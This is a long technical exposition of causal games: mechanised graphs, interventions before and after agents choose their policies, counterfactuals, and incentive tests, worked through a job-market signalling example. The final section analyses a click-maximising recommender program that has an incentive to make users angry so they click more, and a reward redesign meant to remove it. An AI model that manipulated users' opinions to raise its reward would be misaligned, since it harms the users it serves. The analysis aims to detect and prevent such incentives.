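The agent chooses $\pi_D$. Everything else is either the probability P(o) of an observation or the expected payoff after each observation and action. Only payoffs downstream of the decision count, since the agent can't influence the others. A mechanism that can change neither part cannot change the best responses. So a mechanism can matter only if, in the graph without arrows between mechanisms, at least one of these conditions holds:

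- it is not d-separated from the agent's payoffs downstream of D, given D and what the agent observes;
- it is not d-separated from what the agent observes.

We delete the arrow from the firm's payoffs to the worker's rule, $\Theta_F \to \Pi_G$, because neither condition for keeping it holds. In the graph without arrows between mechanisms, $\Theta_F$ leads only to F, and no arrow leaves F. Any longer path would have to enter F and leave against an arrow, and such a path is blocked because F is unobserved. This fits the worker's best responses, which depend on the firm only through its hiring probabilities. The hard-working go when the gap is above 1/5, and the lazy when it is above 2/5. The firm's payoffs still affect the worker's rule through the firm's rule, but someone who knows whom the firm hires can predict the worker's behaviour without knowing the firm's payoffs. We also delete the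 arrow from the worker's payoffs to the firm's rule, for the same kind of reason.

The arrow from the share of hard-working people to the worker's rule, $\Theta_T \to \Pi_G$, stays, which is more surprising because workers know their own temperament and the thresholds of 1/5 and 2/5 do not depend on p. It stays because the worker observes T and $\Theta_T$ sets the probabilities of T, so the second condition holds. For example, suppose the gap is 3/10. If p is 1/2, the only best response is for hard-working people to go to university and lazy people to stay away. If p is 1, there are no lazy workers, so a rule that would send them to university too is also a best response. The set of best responses therefore depends on p.

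The set is the same for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so the arrow depends only on the cases p = 0 and p = 1. Fox's proof that the test never keeps a useless arrow also relies on extreme cases. He constructs a game in which a mechanism makes some observation impossible, so a bad response to that observation does no harm until the mechanism changes. Koller and Milch's notion of relevance uses only the condition about payoffs and would delete this arrow. It ignores what a rule prescribes in situations that never arise, which is all that changes here.

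Six of the eight possible arrows remain, including both arrows in the loop. The arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's, $\Pi_G \to \Pi_J$, remains because the firm observes the degree. Observing G opens the path $\Pi_G \to G \leftarrow T \to F$, because two arrows on the path point into G. What the firm can infer about temperament from a degree therefore depends on which people go to university.

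An arrow that remains after the test shows only that the mechanism can matter for some payoffs and probabilities. If a job were worth nothing to the worker, no hiring rule could give anyone a reason to go to university, and $\Pi_J \to \Pi_G$ would have no effect although the graph would still contain it. The test also applies only to best response. For another rationality relation, one has to work out which probabilities determine the permitted responses, then check which mechanisms can change them.

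### What the construction gives up

Causal modellers commonly assume that the mechanisms in a system are independent, so that changing one does not change the others and learning one gives no information about the others. Games violate both parts of this assumption. In towns where nobody goes to university, for example, firms might hire everybody if half of workers are hard-working and nobody if only a quarter are. Across many such towns, the share of hard-working people would predict the hiring rule, and a researcher who changed the share would also change the rule.

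Only the decision rules lose their autonomy. Arrows between mechanisms never point into a parameter variable, so probabilities and payoffs are still autonomous, much as Lucas treated people's preferences as unchanged when policy changed. The rationality relations have to be autonomous too. The model doesn't cover a firm that starts to satisfice when the government opens a lottery for university places, unless the modeller changes the firm's rationality relation as part of the intervention.

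Dawid could treat a soft intervention on a variable and a hard intervention on its mechanism as the same thing. With several agents, the two may have different effects. Changing $\Pi_G$ gives the firm a reason to revise $\Pi_J$, but changing how the worker decides at G itself leaves the firm's rule as it was. The framework uses this difference to separate interventions that agents could anticipate from those they could not.

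Hammond and colleagues also assume that all agents know the values of all the parameter variables, which they describe as a common prior. The firm does not know whether a given applicant is lazy, but it knows the worker's payoffs and that half of all workers are lazy. If the firm wrongly believed that only a quarter were hard-working, and nobody went to university, it would reject everybody, although hiring everybody would earn it 1/2 per applicant. The graph cannot represent this mistake because it has an arrow from the true share to the firm's rule and no node for the firm's belief about the share. Hammond and colleagues say that one can relax the assumption, but they leave aside the complications of doing so.

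## Interventions before and after agents choose their policies

To calculate the effect of changing the worker's education, $G$, or the rule the worker uses to choose it, $\Pi_G$, we need a diagram whose arrows are causal. Hammond and colleagues define a causal game as an influence diagram that becomes a causal Bayesian network whatever decision rules the agents adopt. In such a network, we can find the effect of setting any variables by cutting the arrows into them, as in the medical example. The definition includes decision rules that are not in equilibrium because an intervention can impose a rule that no agent would have chosen.

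For example, suppose the firm also reads a reference letter that reflects the applicant's temperament. The natural diagram has an arrow from temperament to the letter. If we reverse that arrow and recalculate the probabilities, we get the same equilibria. The reversed diagram is a valid influence diagram but not a causal game, because it implies that forging a letter would make the applicant hard-working.

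### Six kinds of question

Pearl's three kinds of question each come in two versions in a causal game. A post-policy question is about the variables in the game once the agents have chosen their policies. A pre-policy question is about the mechanisms, such as a worker's decision rule. Hammond and colleagues illustrate the six combinations with questions about how well off the worker is.

| | Post-policy | Pre-policy |
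|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The worker went to university: $P^{\pi}(w \mid g)$ | The worker's rule is always to go: $P(w \mid \bar\pi_G)$ |
| Intervention | Someone forces the worker to go: $P^{\pi}(w_g)$ | A lottery decides whether the worker goes: $P(w_{\hat\pi_G})$ |
| Counterfactual | The worker did not go, but what if the worker had? $P^{\pi}(w_g \mid \neg g)$ | The worker's rule is never to go, but what if it had been always to go? $P(w_{\bar\pi_G} \mid \tilde\pi_G)$ |

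Here w is the worker's payoff, g means going to university, ¬g means not going, and π is the policy profile in force. The rules $\bar\pi_G$, $\hat\pi_G$ and $\tilde\pi_G$ are "always go", "let the lottery decide" and "never go", respectively. Observations appear after the vertical bar, and interventions appear as subscripts on w. The counterfactual questions also require a structural causal game, with its background variables.

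For a post-policy intervention, we solve the original game and then alter the result. For a pre-policy intervention, we alter the game and then solve it. Hammond and colleagues cover both with one definition:

$$P^{\mathcal R}(x_I) = \{\,P^{\pi}(x_I) : \pi \in \mathcal R(M_I)\,\}$$

where I is the intervention, $M_I$ is the mechanised game after it, and $\mathcal R(M_I)$ is the set of rational outcomes of that game. The answer is therefore a set, with one entry for each rational outcome. If I changes only ordinary variables, the rational outcomes are those of the original game. If I changes a decision rule, it replaces the rationality relation for that decision. Under the lottery, for instance, the worker's new relation permits a single rule, whatever the firm does.

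Hammond and colleagues stress that pre-policy and post-policy interventions differ in what agents know when they choose their policies. If the government secretly picks its students a year before the firm writes its hiring policy, the intervention is post-policy, because the firm can't take it into account. If the government announces today a lottery that it will hold next year, the intervention is pre-policy. In both cases the worker's education comes before the firm's decision about the job. The terms suggest a difference in timing, and *Discovering Agents* (2022) explains them that way, saying that agents can adapt to an intervention made before they select their policies. Real interventions are often known to only some agents, and *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) adds this case to the theory.

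Whether an intervention should be modelled as pre-policy or post-policy depends on its purpose. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) computes a post-policy intervention in a game where an adversary decides whether to launch an aggressive operation. A measure meant to deter the adversary would have to be pre-policy, because it can work only if the adversary knows about it before choosing a policy.

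### Seeing a graduate and sending someone to university

The job market has three kinds of equilibrium: nobody goes to university, half of the hard-working go, or everybody goes. As before, a and b are the firm's probabilities of offering a job to a graduate and to a non-graduate.

Suppose first that we see a worker at university. This rules out the equilibrium in which nobody goes. If only hard-working people go, this worker is hard-working, gets the job and earns 4. If everybody goes, the worker may have either temperament and earns (4 + 3)/2 = 7/2 on average. The answer is the set {7/2, 4}.

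Now suppose we learn that the worker's rule is always to go. Only the equilibrium in which everybody goes contains this rule, so the only answer is 7/2. We learn more from the rule than from seeing one graduate, who could have come from either equilibrium.

If the government instead secretly forces a worker to go to university, we can't rule out any equilibrium, because a forced decision is no evidence of what people normally choose. It is also no evidence of the worker's temperament, so university lowers this worker's payoff by 3/2 on average, and the expected payoff is 5a − 3/2. In the two equilibria where some people choose to go, a is 1 and the expected payoff is 7/2. In the equilibrium where nobody chooses to go, a can be any number from 0 to 1, so the expected payoff can be anything from −3/2 to 7/2.

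Hammond and colleagues give only −3/2 and 7/2 as the answer, but by their own definition it is the whole interval between them. The endpoints are enough for a reader interested only in the worst and best cases, though they could suggest that the firm either hires every such worker or rejects every one. There is also an equilibrium in which the firm would hire three graduates in ten, and the forced worker's expected payoff is zero.

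The interval is wide because the firm never meets a graduate in this equilibrium, so Nash equilibrium does not limit how it would treat one. Game theorists have stricter definitions of equilibrium, meant to exclude implausible behaviour in situations that never arise. Hammond and colleagues adapt two of them to influence diagrams, but neither narrows the interval.

Subgame perfection requires agents to play best responses in every part of the game that can be analysed separately. The job market has no smaller part that can be analysed on its own, because each side's best rule depends on the other's, so subgame perfection rules out none of its Nash equilibria.

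Trembling-hand perfection requires, roughly, that a policy profile be the limit of equilibria in which agents make increasingly rare mistakes. But the modeller may choose who makes more mistakes. If lazy workers go to university by mistake twice as often as hard-working ones, exactly a third of these accidental graduates are hard-working, so the firm is indifferent about hiring them and every value of a remains possible. If lazy workers make this mistake less than twice as often, the firm would hire any graduate, and the answer is 7/2 in every equilibrium. Nothing in the payoffs supports or contradicts this second assumption.

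If the government announces that it is sending everybody to university, the firm knows that graduates are a fair sample of workers. It therefore hires them, and the worker earns 7/2.

### A secret lottery and an announced one

Suppose that a lottery sends each worker to university with probability 1/2, whatever the worker's temperament. If the firm knows this, it knows that half of graduates and half of non-graduates are hard-working. That is more than the third it needs, so it hires everybody. The worker always gets the job and goes to university half the time, for an average payoff of

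$$5 - \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac32 = \tfrac{17}{4}$$

This answer is unique, although the original game has infinitely many equilibria. Fixing $\Pi_G$ cuts the arrows into it, including the one from the firm's rule, so the loop between the two rules disappears. We then only need to find the firm's best response to a known rule.

If the lottery is secret, the firm keeps whatever policy it had. The worker is a graduate half the time and expects

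$$\tfrac12\left(5a - \tfrac32\right) + \tfrac12 \cdot 5b = \tfrac52(a+b) - \tfrac34$$

The value of b is 1 if nobody goes to university, 4/5 if half of the hard-working go, and at most 3/5 if everybody goes. The table gives the worker's average payoff for each equilibrium that the firm's policy might come from.

| Original equilibrium | No intervention | Secretly forced to go | Secret lottery | Announced lottery |
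|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes | 5 | −3/2 to 7/2 | 7/4 to 17/4 | 17/4 |
| Half of the hard-working go | 4 | 7/2 | 15/4 | 17/4 |
| Everybody goes | 7/2 | 7/2 | 7/4 to 13/4 | 17/4 |

The answer is therefore the interval from 7/4 to 17/4 under the secret lottery and 17/4 under the announced one. Both lotteries send the same people to university, so the difference between the last two columns is due entirely to the firm's adaptation. This adaptation raises the worker's payoff by 1/2 in the equilibrium where half of the hard-working go, by between 1 and 5/2 where everybody goes, and by between 0 and 5/2 where nobody does. The firm also benefits from knowing about the lottery, since it earns 1/2 per applicant when the lottery is announced and (a + b − 1)/2 when it is secret, which is never more than 1/2 and can be 0.

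The secret lottery lowers the worker's payoff in every row. The two sets of payoffs alone don't show this, because the payoffs without intervention (5, 4 or 7/2) overlap with the range for the secret lottery. Secret force never helps the worker either. This follows from the definition of Nash equilibrium. A secret change to one agent's rule is equivalent to that agent changing its own policy while everyone else's stays the same, and in an equilibrium no such change raises that agent's payoff. The argument assumes that the imposed rule uses only information the agent already had.

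An announced change has no such limit, because the other agents respond. Compared with no intervention, the announced lottery raises the worker's payoff by 1/4 or 3/4 in the equilibria where some people go to university, and lowers it by 3/4 where nobody does. Whether the lottery is good for workers therefore depends on which equilibrium holds before the government announces it.

We cannot predict how the worker fares under the lottery's rule by conditioning on that rule, because no equilibrium of the original game contains it. If education is random, the firm hires everybody, and then the worker has no reason to pay for university. Imposing the rule does give an answer, which is 17/4.

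The same distinction applies to variables that nobody chooses. Suppose the share of hard-working people falls from a half to a quarter without anyone noticing. The firm's policy stays the same, and the worker's average payoff is 5, 4 or 13/4, depending on the equilibrium. If everybody knows about the fall, none of the original equilibria survives. There are now two possibilities:

- Nobody goes to university, the firm rejects all non-graduates, and it would hire at most one graduate in five. The worker gets 0.
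- All hard-working people and two thirds of lazy people go, and the firm hires two fifths of graduates and nobody else. The worker gets 1/4 on average.

Here the worker would much rather the firm did not know about the intervention. Whether the firm's adaptation helps or hurts workers depends on the intervention. Its response to the lottery helps them, but its response to a lazier population hurts them.

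### Changing an action and changing its rule

The secret lottery is a soft intervention on the action G, and the announced lottery is a hard intervention on its decision rule $\Pi_G$. Both make G a coin toss, but the worker's payoffs can differ by as much as 5/2 because the firm responds only to the intervention on the rule.

Hammond and colleagues treat the two kinds of intervention as essentially equivalent when there is only one agent, provided that its decision rules do not depend on one another in a loop. This is true if the agent makes a single decision and the intervention is on that decision, since no other rule could respond. Otherwise the claim seems too broad. For example, a traveller may have to pack without seeing the weather at the destination, where the chance of rain has risen from 10% to 90%. A traveller who knows about the change packs an umbrella, and one who does not gets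 wet. So even with one agent, a soft intervention on the weather differs from a hard intervention on its mechanism.

A single calculation can also combine pre-policy and post-policy interventions. Suppose the government announces the lottery and secretly guarantees one worker a place. The firm responds to the lottery by hiring everybody, so this worker's expected payoff is 5 − 3/2 = 7/2. The announcement removes the risk of −3/2 that a secretly forced worker faces in the original game.

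### A ban on price discrimination

Regulators usually limit what firms may do rather than dictate exactly what they do. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, proposed to ban insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. Insurers learn of such a ban before they set their prices, so Hammond and colleagues model it as a pre-policy intervention. The intervention replaces each insurer's rationality relation with one that permits only pricing rules that ignore whether a customer is already with that insurer.

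The model has two insurers and one customer, with figures from the British home insurance market between 2013 and 2018. A policy costs the insurer £206 and is worth £296 to the customer. Switching insurers costs £38, and 28% of customers never switch. The first insurer starts with 60% of the customers. Without the ban, both insurers charge new customers £206 and existing ones £244, the most they can charge without losing the customers who are willing to switch.

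Hammond and colleagues report that the ban leaves customers worse off on average, although the Authority expected them to be better off. The first insurer charges £288 and the second £250, and the customer's average benefit falls from £52 to about £23. Hammond and colleagues explain that insurers profit more by keeping prices high for customers who will not switch than by competing for the others.

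However, the reported prices do not appear to be an equilibrium of the model, because one of the insurers would want to change its price. The first insurer's mobile customers pay £288 whether they stay or switch, since switching means paying £250 plus £38 for the switch itself. If they stay, the second insurer sells only to its own customers, at a profit of £44 each, and could raise its price to £295 without losing any of them. If they switch, the first insurer could keep them all by charging £1 less. The example shows how to state a ban as an intervention, but its figures are not good evidence that the ban would hurt customers.

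### Interventions on a game tree

Hammond and colleagues grant that in a model as simple as the insurance market, a pre-policy intervention amounts to solving a slightly different game. Game theorists could make both pre-policy and post-policy interventions on a game tree. They could change the probabilities on some branches before the agents choose their strategies, which creates a new game, or afterwards, when every branch already has a probability.

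The game tree for the job market first branches on the worker's temperament. The worker then chooses at one of two points, and the firm at one of four. An intervention that sends the worker to university has to change both points where the worker chooses. The tree does not show that these points represent the same real-world decision, so the modeller has to specify which points belong together.

A game tree puts all its variables in a fixed order, even when the order has no meaning. Ralph and Alice choose between boxing and opera at the same time, but a tree has to place one of them first, say Ralph. An intervention on a tree can depend only on what comes earlier on the same path, so the modeller can make Alice copy Ralph but cannot make Ralph copy Alice without redrawing the tree. A causal game has no arrow between their choices, and an intervention can add one in either direction.

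Some variables may also have no value on some paths. If a worker can end the game by emigrating, the firm makes no decision on that path, so the question of what it decides there has no defined answer.

Finally, a tree has no nodes for decision rules, so it does not show whose strategies an intervention could affect, and one generally has to solve the whole game again after each pre-policy change. With a mechanised graph, one only has to recompute the rules that the change can reach through the arrows between mechanisms, which can save a lot of work in a large game. In the job market, this saves no work when payoffs or temperament change, because every such change reaches both rules through the loop. It does save work when the intervention fixes one of the rules, as the lottery does.

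## What would have happened in a game that was played differently

In the equilibrium where nobody goes to university, the firm's policy still includes the probability that it would hire a graduate if it met one. Game theorists argued about such counterfactual claims in the 1990s because the usual account of how rational players behave in a game with several moves depends on them.

### What a player would do at a point nobody reaches

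Suppose Ann and Bob take turns, and each can stop the game or continue it.

1. Ann moves first. If she stops, each gets 2.
2. If she continues, Bob moves. If he stops, each gets 1.
3. If he continues, Ann moves again. If she stops, each gets 0, and if she continues, each gets 3.

The usual way to solve a game like this is backward induction, which starts from the last move. Ann would continue there, because 3 is more than 0. Bob can work this out, so he would continue at his move. Ann can work that out too, so she continues at the start, and each gets 3.

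Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that players who see every earlier move must follow backward induction if their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows that everybody is rational, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. In 1996 Robert Stalnaker argued that they need not follow it. Suppose Ann plans to stop at once, though she would continue at the last move if the game got that far, and Bob plans to stop at his move. Each knows the other's plan. Ann's plan is rational, because continuing would get her only 1. If Bob did get to move, Ann would have made a choice that costs her money, given what she knows. He might conclude that she makes mistakes and will make another at the last move. That belief would be false, but it would make stopping rational for him. Two rational players can therefore end up with 2 each.

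The two theorists disagree about what stays fixed when we imagine Bob getting his move. Both hold fixed what each player would do from that point on. Aumann also holds fixed what Bob knows about Ann's plan, which makes it irrational for Bob to stop. Stalnaker lets Bob change his mind about Ann because she has surprised him. In 2001 Joseph Halpern built a single model in which both results are true. Aumann's theorem holds if players keep their beliefs about the rest of the game when they imagine reaching a point, and it can fail if they may revise those beliefs. In 1999 Halpern had examined another logic for such reasoning, Dov Samet's "hypothetical knowledge", and showed that the ordinary logic of counterfactuals and knowledge could express it, but only under assumptions that he considered unreasonable in general.

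A causal game does not settle this dispute. If someone secretly sends a worker to university when nobody else goes, every policy stays the same, and the firm treats the unexpected graduate as its rule already prescribes. This is consistent with both theorists' views. But Nash equilibrium does not require the rule to be rational at a point that play never reaches, so the model does not determine how the firm would explain the graduate's presence. A modeller with a view on this has to build it into the firm's rationality relation.

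### The coin behind a mixed choice

To ask what would have happened to a particular worker, we need equations and background variables, as we did for the patient who died without the drug. In a structural causal game, each of the game's variables is a fixed function of its parents and its own background variable. Formally, the game must become a structural causal model whenever we fill in deterministic decision rules. In the job market, one background variable determines the worker's temperament, another affects the worker's decision, and a third affects the firm's. The payoffs don't need background variables because the other variables determine them.

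Hammond and colleagues assume that the background variables are independent and that nobody can observe them or intervene on them. They recommend the simpler causal game to anyone who doesn't need counterfactuals, because it requires less knowledge of how each variable comes about.

Mixed decision rules cause a problem for counterfactuals, because a rationality relation determines the probability of each action, but many different functions of a background variable can produce the same probabilities. Suppose a worker goes to university with probability 1/2 whatever their temperament, and the firm hires everybody, which is its best response. If a lazy worker went, whether they would also have gone if they had been hard-working depends on which function determines their choice.

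| How the worker decides | Probability of going if hard-working | Expected payoff if hard-working |
|---|---|---|
| One coin, and both temperaments go on heads | 1 | 4 |
| A separate coin for each temperament | 1/2 | 9/2 |
| One coin, but the hard-working go on heads and the lazy on tails | 0 | 5 |

The three workers follow the same decision rule, and no experiment could distinguish them. Even if someone assigned temperaments at random, half the workers of each temperament would go to university in all three cases. But the answer to the question is "certainly" for one worker and "certainly not" for another.

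More generally, suppose the hard-working go with probability x and the lazy with probability y. The probability that a lazy worker who went would also have gone if hard-working can then be anything in the range

$$\frac{\max(0,\;x+y-1)}{y} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{\min(x,y)}{y}$$

The range shrinks to a single value when x or y is 0 or 1. This always happens in the job market's three families of equilibria, where the worker and the firm each randomize after at most one observation, but not under the lottery, which randomizes for both temperaments.

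The medical model also contained a choice of this kind. Its equation for prescriptions set X = 1 if Z = $U_X$, so a patient with high blood pressure who got the drug would certainly not have got it with normal blood pressure. With separate coins for high and normal blood pressure, the probability of getting it would have been 10%.

### Independent noise and its cost

Hammond and colleagues use separate coins. In their construction, the background variable for a decision D is a whole collection of independent variables, one for each combination of a decision rule π and an observation o:

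$$P(E_D^{\pi,o} = d) = \pi(d \mid o), \qquad D = E_D^{\pi,o}$$

For each rule π and observation o, an action is drawn in advance with the probabilities that π gives for o. An agent that uses π and observes o takes that action. If the agent has the same rule and the same observation in the imagined world, it takes the same action there. If either differs, it takes the action drawn for the new pair, and the original action gives no information about what that is.

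Averaging over the envelopes recovers the original decision rule, so equilibria, predictions and the effects of interventions are the same as in the causal game. Hammond and colleagues also considered letting agents choose the distribution of their own noise. They decided against it partly because a decision rule would then be a different kind of object in a structural causal game than in a causal game. Letting agents choose would also allow interventions upstream of the noise, which structural causal models rule out.

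The construction suits an agent who looks at the situation and then tosses a coin, but not one who draws a complete plan at the start and follows it. For agents who never forget anything, the difference usually doesn't matter to game theorists, because for any way of drawing plans there is a way of randomizing separately at each decision that gives every outcome the same probability. Counterfactuals can still differ. A worker who tosses a coin to choose between the plans "always go" and "never go" is in the first row of the table, and one who tosses it to choose between "go only if hard-working" and "go only if lazy" is in the last.

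The announced lottery shows a more serious problem. Suppose it picks a lazy worker. A real ballot doesn't depend on temperament, so it would have picked the same person if they had been hard-working. But the construction uses a different envelope for each temperament, so it gives only a 1/2 probability that the worker would still have been picked. If the lottery is secret, the modeller can replace the worker's equation with a single new coin, and the probability becomes 1. The two lotteries can therefore give different answers even if they use the same ballot. Adding the ballot to the graph as a variable that the worker observes and obeys removes the discrepancy.

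Small changes to the rule also have implausibly large effects. Suppose the firm rejects a non-graduate under a rule that hires 80% of them. The probability that it would have hired this person under a rule that hires 81% is 81%, because the new rule comes with a new envelope. If the firm instead draws a number between 0 and 100 for each applicant and hires those whose number is below its hiring rate, the rejected applicant's number is above 80. The firm would have hired this applicant under the 81% rule only if the number is below 81, which has a probability of 5%.

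Hammond and colleagues propose using independent noise when we know nothing about how agents randomize, and they note that many other constructions would work. A modeller who knows how an agent randomizes should use that knowledge. The choice of construction also matters for definitions of intention, deception or blame that depend on what an agent would have done in other circumstances.

### How much we still know after an intervention

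Evidence about one worker is often evidence about the equilibrium too. For example, if a worker did not go to university, we can rule out the equilibrium in which every worker goes. Is this evidence about the equilibrium still useful in an imagined world where the agents may have chosen other policies?

The steps are still abduction, action and prediction, but we carry out abduction separately for each equilibrium consistent with the observation. In the action step, we also recompute any decision rules the intervention may have changed.

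If the intervention is secret, no agent responds to it, so every decision rule stays the same. If agents know about it, we need to decide which rules to carry over. The general definition collects the pairs of equilibria to consider:

$$\{(\pi,\pi') : \pi \in \mathcal R(M \mid z),\; \pi' \in \mathcal R(M_I),\; \pi(I) = \pi'(I)\}$$

Here z is the observation, $\mathcal R(M \mid z)$ contains the equilibria of the original game that are consistent with it, and $\mathcal R(M_I)$ contains the equilibria after the intervention I. We write π(I) for the decision rules that we assume the intervention does not change. The answer to the counterfactual question has one entry for each pair.

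Hammond and colleagues discuss two ways to choose these rules. Their simplicity principle carries over none of them, so one solves the altered game from scratch, and any of its equilibria may be the one that would have come about. They follow this principle in their article because it is simpler and closer to earlier work on causal models with loops, but it can discard relevant knowledge. Suppose we know that Ralph and Alice always go to the opera rather than the boxing match. An ice-cream seller sees where they go and decides whether to set up a stall there. The stall earns 10 at the opera and 4 at the boxing match, minus a licence fee, which the city openly raises from 1 to 2. What would the seller have earned if the fee had already been 2?

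The sensible answer is 8, since the fee gives Ralph and Alice no reason to change their plans. But under the simplicity principle, we solve their game again as well, so the equilibrium in which both go to the boxing match is possible and 2 is also an answer.

The alternative, the closest possible world principle, keeps as many decision rules as the intervention allows. The algorithm first keeps every rule that the intervention neither sets nor can reach through the arrows between mechanisms. It then goes through the other rules in order of dependence, treating rules that depend on one another in a loop as a single block. It keeps a block if its set of rational responses is the same before and after the intervention. This comparison is necessary because an intervention can reach a rule without changing its rational responses, and then there is no reason to recompute the rule.

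For Ralph and Alice this gives the right answer. In the job market it helps less, because the worker's rule and the firm's rule form one block. Suppose nobody goes to university and the government openly makes university slightly cheaper for hard-working people. The change alters the equilibria of the block, so we have to recompute both rules. All three kinds of equilibrium are then possible again, although most people would expect that such a small change wouldn't lead anyone to go.

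Under both principles, we keep what we have learned about the worker. Suppose we see someone at university and ask what they would have earned if the government had introduced the lottery openly. With the lottery, the firm hires everybody. If this worker comes from the equilibrium in which only hard-working people go to university, they are hard-working and would have earned 5 − 1/2 = 9/2 on average. If they come from the equilibrium in which everybody goes, they are equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and would have earned 17/4 on average, the same as a worker we know nothing about.

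### The worker who did not go

A worker did not go to university. What would have happened if someone had secretly sent them?

The observation rules out the equilibrium in which everybody goes to university, leaving the other two. In the equilibrium where nobody goes, the worker's choice is no evidence of temperament, so the answer is the same as for any worker secretly sent to university. It ranges from −3/2 to 7/2, depending on a, the firm's probability of hiring a graduate.

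If half of the hard-working go, three quarters of all workers stay away, and a third of those are hard-working. The firm hires every graduate, so the worker would have earned

$$\tfrac13 \cdot 4 + \tfrac23 \cdot 3 = \tfrac{10}{3}$$

| Equilibrium | Probability that this worker is hard-working | Payoff without university | Payoff if secretly sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes | 1/2 | 5 | −3/2 to 7/2 |
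| Half of the hard-working go | 1/3 | 4 | 10/3 |

The answer is therefore the interval from −3/2 to 7/2, which includes 10/3. Hammond and colleagues give 7/2 as the only answer, including in the journal version. This appears to be a mistake. Among the equilibria consistent with the observation, only those in which nobody goes and the firm would hire every graduate give 7/2. Their own answer for a worker we know nothing about includes −3/2, from an equilibrium where nobody goes, and observing that one worker didn't go can't rule out that equilibrium.

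We can check the 10/3 against the average over all workers. In the equilibrium where half of the hard-working go, a worker about whom we know nothing would expect 7/2 after being secretly sent. A quarter of all workers go anyway and earn 4, and the rest would expect 10/3 if secretly sent. The average over everyone is 1/4 · 4 + 3/4 · 10/3 = 7/2.

Fox also asks whether the firm would have hired a lazy worker who did not go to university if that worker had gone. If half of the hard-working workers go, the firm would certainly have hired the lazy worker. If nobody goes, the probability that the firm would have hired the lazy worker is a, which can take any value.

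On average, workers who stayed away would not have gained by going. If half of the hard-working workers go, a hard-working non-graduate would have earned 4 either way, and a lazy one would have earned 3 instead of 4. But suppose we also know that the firm rejected this worker, as it does with one non-graduate in five. We learn nothing more about the worker's temperament from the rejection, because the firm can't see it. The worker earned nothing and would have earned 10/3 on average with a degree. Staying away was rational, but the worker would have got the job by going, just as the person who lost the coin bet by calling heads would have won by calling tails.

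### The worker who never goes

Suppose we know that the worker's rule is never to go to university. How well would the worker have done if the rule had been always to go, and the firm had known that?

Only the equilibrium in which nobody goes to university contains the worker's actual rule, so the worker was earning 5. Openly setting $\Pi_G$ to "always go" is the same intervention as announcing that everybody will be sent to university, so the firm hires every graduate and the worker earns 7/2. Both principles give this answer, because the firm's best responses to the new rule differ from its best responses to the old one. If the firm had not known about the change, it would have kept its old rule, and the worker's earnings could again have been anything from −3/2 to 7/2.

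Hammond and colleagues also arrive at 7/2 here. They say that the equilibria after the intervention are the same as the original game's equilibria in which everybody goes, which is not quite right. In those original equilibria, the firm can hire at most 3/5 of non-graduates, because otherwise lazy workers would stay away. After the intervention, no worker can respond to the firm's offer to non-graduates, so the firm may hire any share of them. This makes no difference to a worker who follows the imposed rule. But if the government secretly exempted one worker, who then stayed at home, that worker could expect anything from 0 to 5, whereas the original equilibria suggest at most 3.

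## The value of information and control when others respond

Counterfactuals also let us define exactly what an agent has reason to learn and to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives four such definitions for a single agent making a single decision. Each comes with a test that requires the graph but no probabilities or payoffs.

One of their examples is a program that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for each click. The program consults a model of the user's opinions (M), which reflects the opinions the user started with (O). It then chooses the posts (D). The posts can change the user's opinions, and clicks (C) depend on the posts and on these later opinions (L):

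O → M → D → L → C, and also O → L and D → C.

### Four tests for a single decision

A variable has value of information if the agent could get a higher expected payoff by seeing it before deciding. To test for this, we add an arrow from the variable to the decision. The variable fails the test if it is d-separated from the agent's payoffs downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. The original opinions O pass because of the path O → L → C. The model M may be imperfect, so knowing O could still help the program forecast clicks. The test does not apply to L because L is an effect of the decision, so the program can't see it before deciding.

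Information that is d-separated from the payoffs is clearly useless. The converse is harder to prove, since a variable can be correlated with the payoff without affecting which action is best. Everitt and colleagues prove it by constructing, for every graph that passes the test, a model in which the information does help. A graph that passes therefore allows the incentive, but whether the incentive exists depends on the model's parameters. The same is true of the other three tests.

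A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that setting the variable to another value would sometimes change the decision. To test for this, we delete the arrows into the decision from observations that fail the first test, then look for a directed path from the variable to the decision. O passes the test because the path O → M → D remains.

An agent can have one of these incentives without the other. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Knowing how many students will fall ill would help, but the lecturer cannot know this in advance, so the decision cannot respond to it. The reverse happens when a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school, and race influences which school they attended. Once the university knows the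 school, race adds nothing to the prediction, yet the prediction may still respond to race through the school. If the university stops using the school, the response incentive disappears, but race gains value of information. A predictor that later got access to race, or to something correlated with it, could then use it to improve its predictions.

A variable has value of control if the agent would gain by choosing the rule that sets it. The test is whether a directed path runs from the variable to a payoff after the same deletion as before. Every variable in the program's diagram passes, including O, which the program cannot affect. An older definition quoted in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains why. It defines value of control as the most that a decision-maker would pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control the variable. In this sense,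 a chess program would value control over its opponent's resignation, but knowing this does not help predict the program's moves.

An instrumental control incentive covers only what the agent can influence through its own decision. The agent has one on X if, for every optimal policy π* and some alternative action d,

$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U \mid o]$$

where o is what the agent observes and U is its total payoff. $U_{X_d}$ is the payoff if the agent acts as it does, but X takes the value it would have had under d. The test is a directed path from the decision through X to a payoff.

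Suppose political posts make the user angry. An angry user clicks on 60% of political posts and a calm user on 30%, while a calm user clicks on 50% of other posts. The program then gets the most clicks by showing political posts. If the user saw political posts but kept the opinions that other posts would have produced, clicks would fall from 60% to 30%. The program therefore has an instrumental control incentive on L. Without the effect on opinions, it would do better to show other posts.

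Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. In the new diagram, arrows from M and D lead to predicted clicks, and L no longer leads to any payoff.

| Variable | Reward for clicks | Reward for predicted clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions (O) | Information, response, control | Response, control |
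| Model of opinions (M) | Information, response, control | Information, response, control |
| Later opinions (L) | Control, instrumental control | None |
| The payoff itself | Control, instrumental control | Control, instrumental control |

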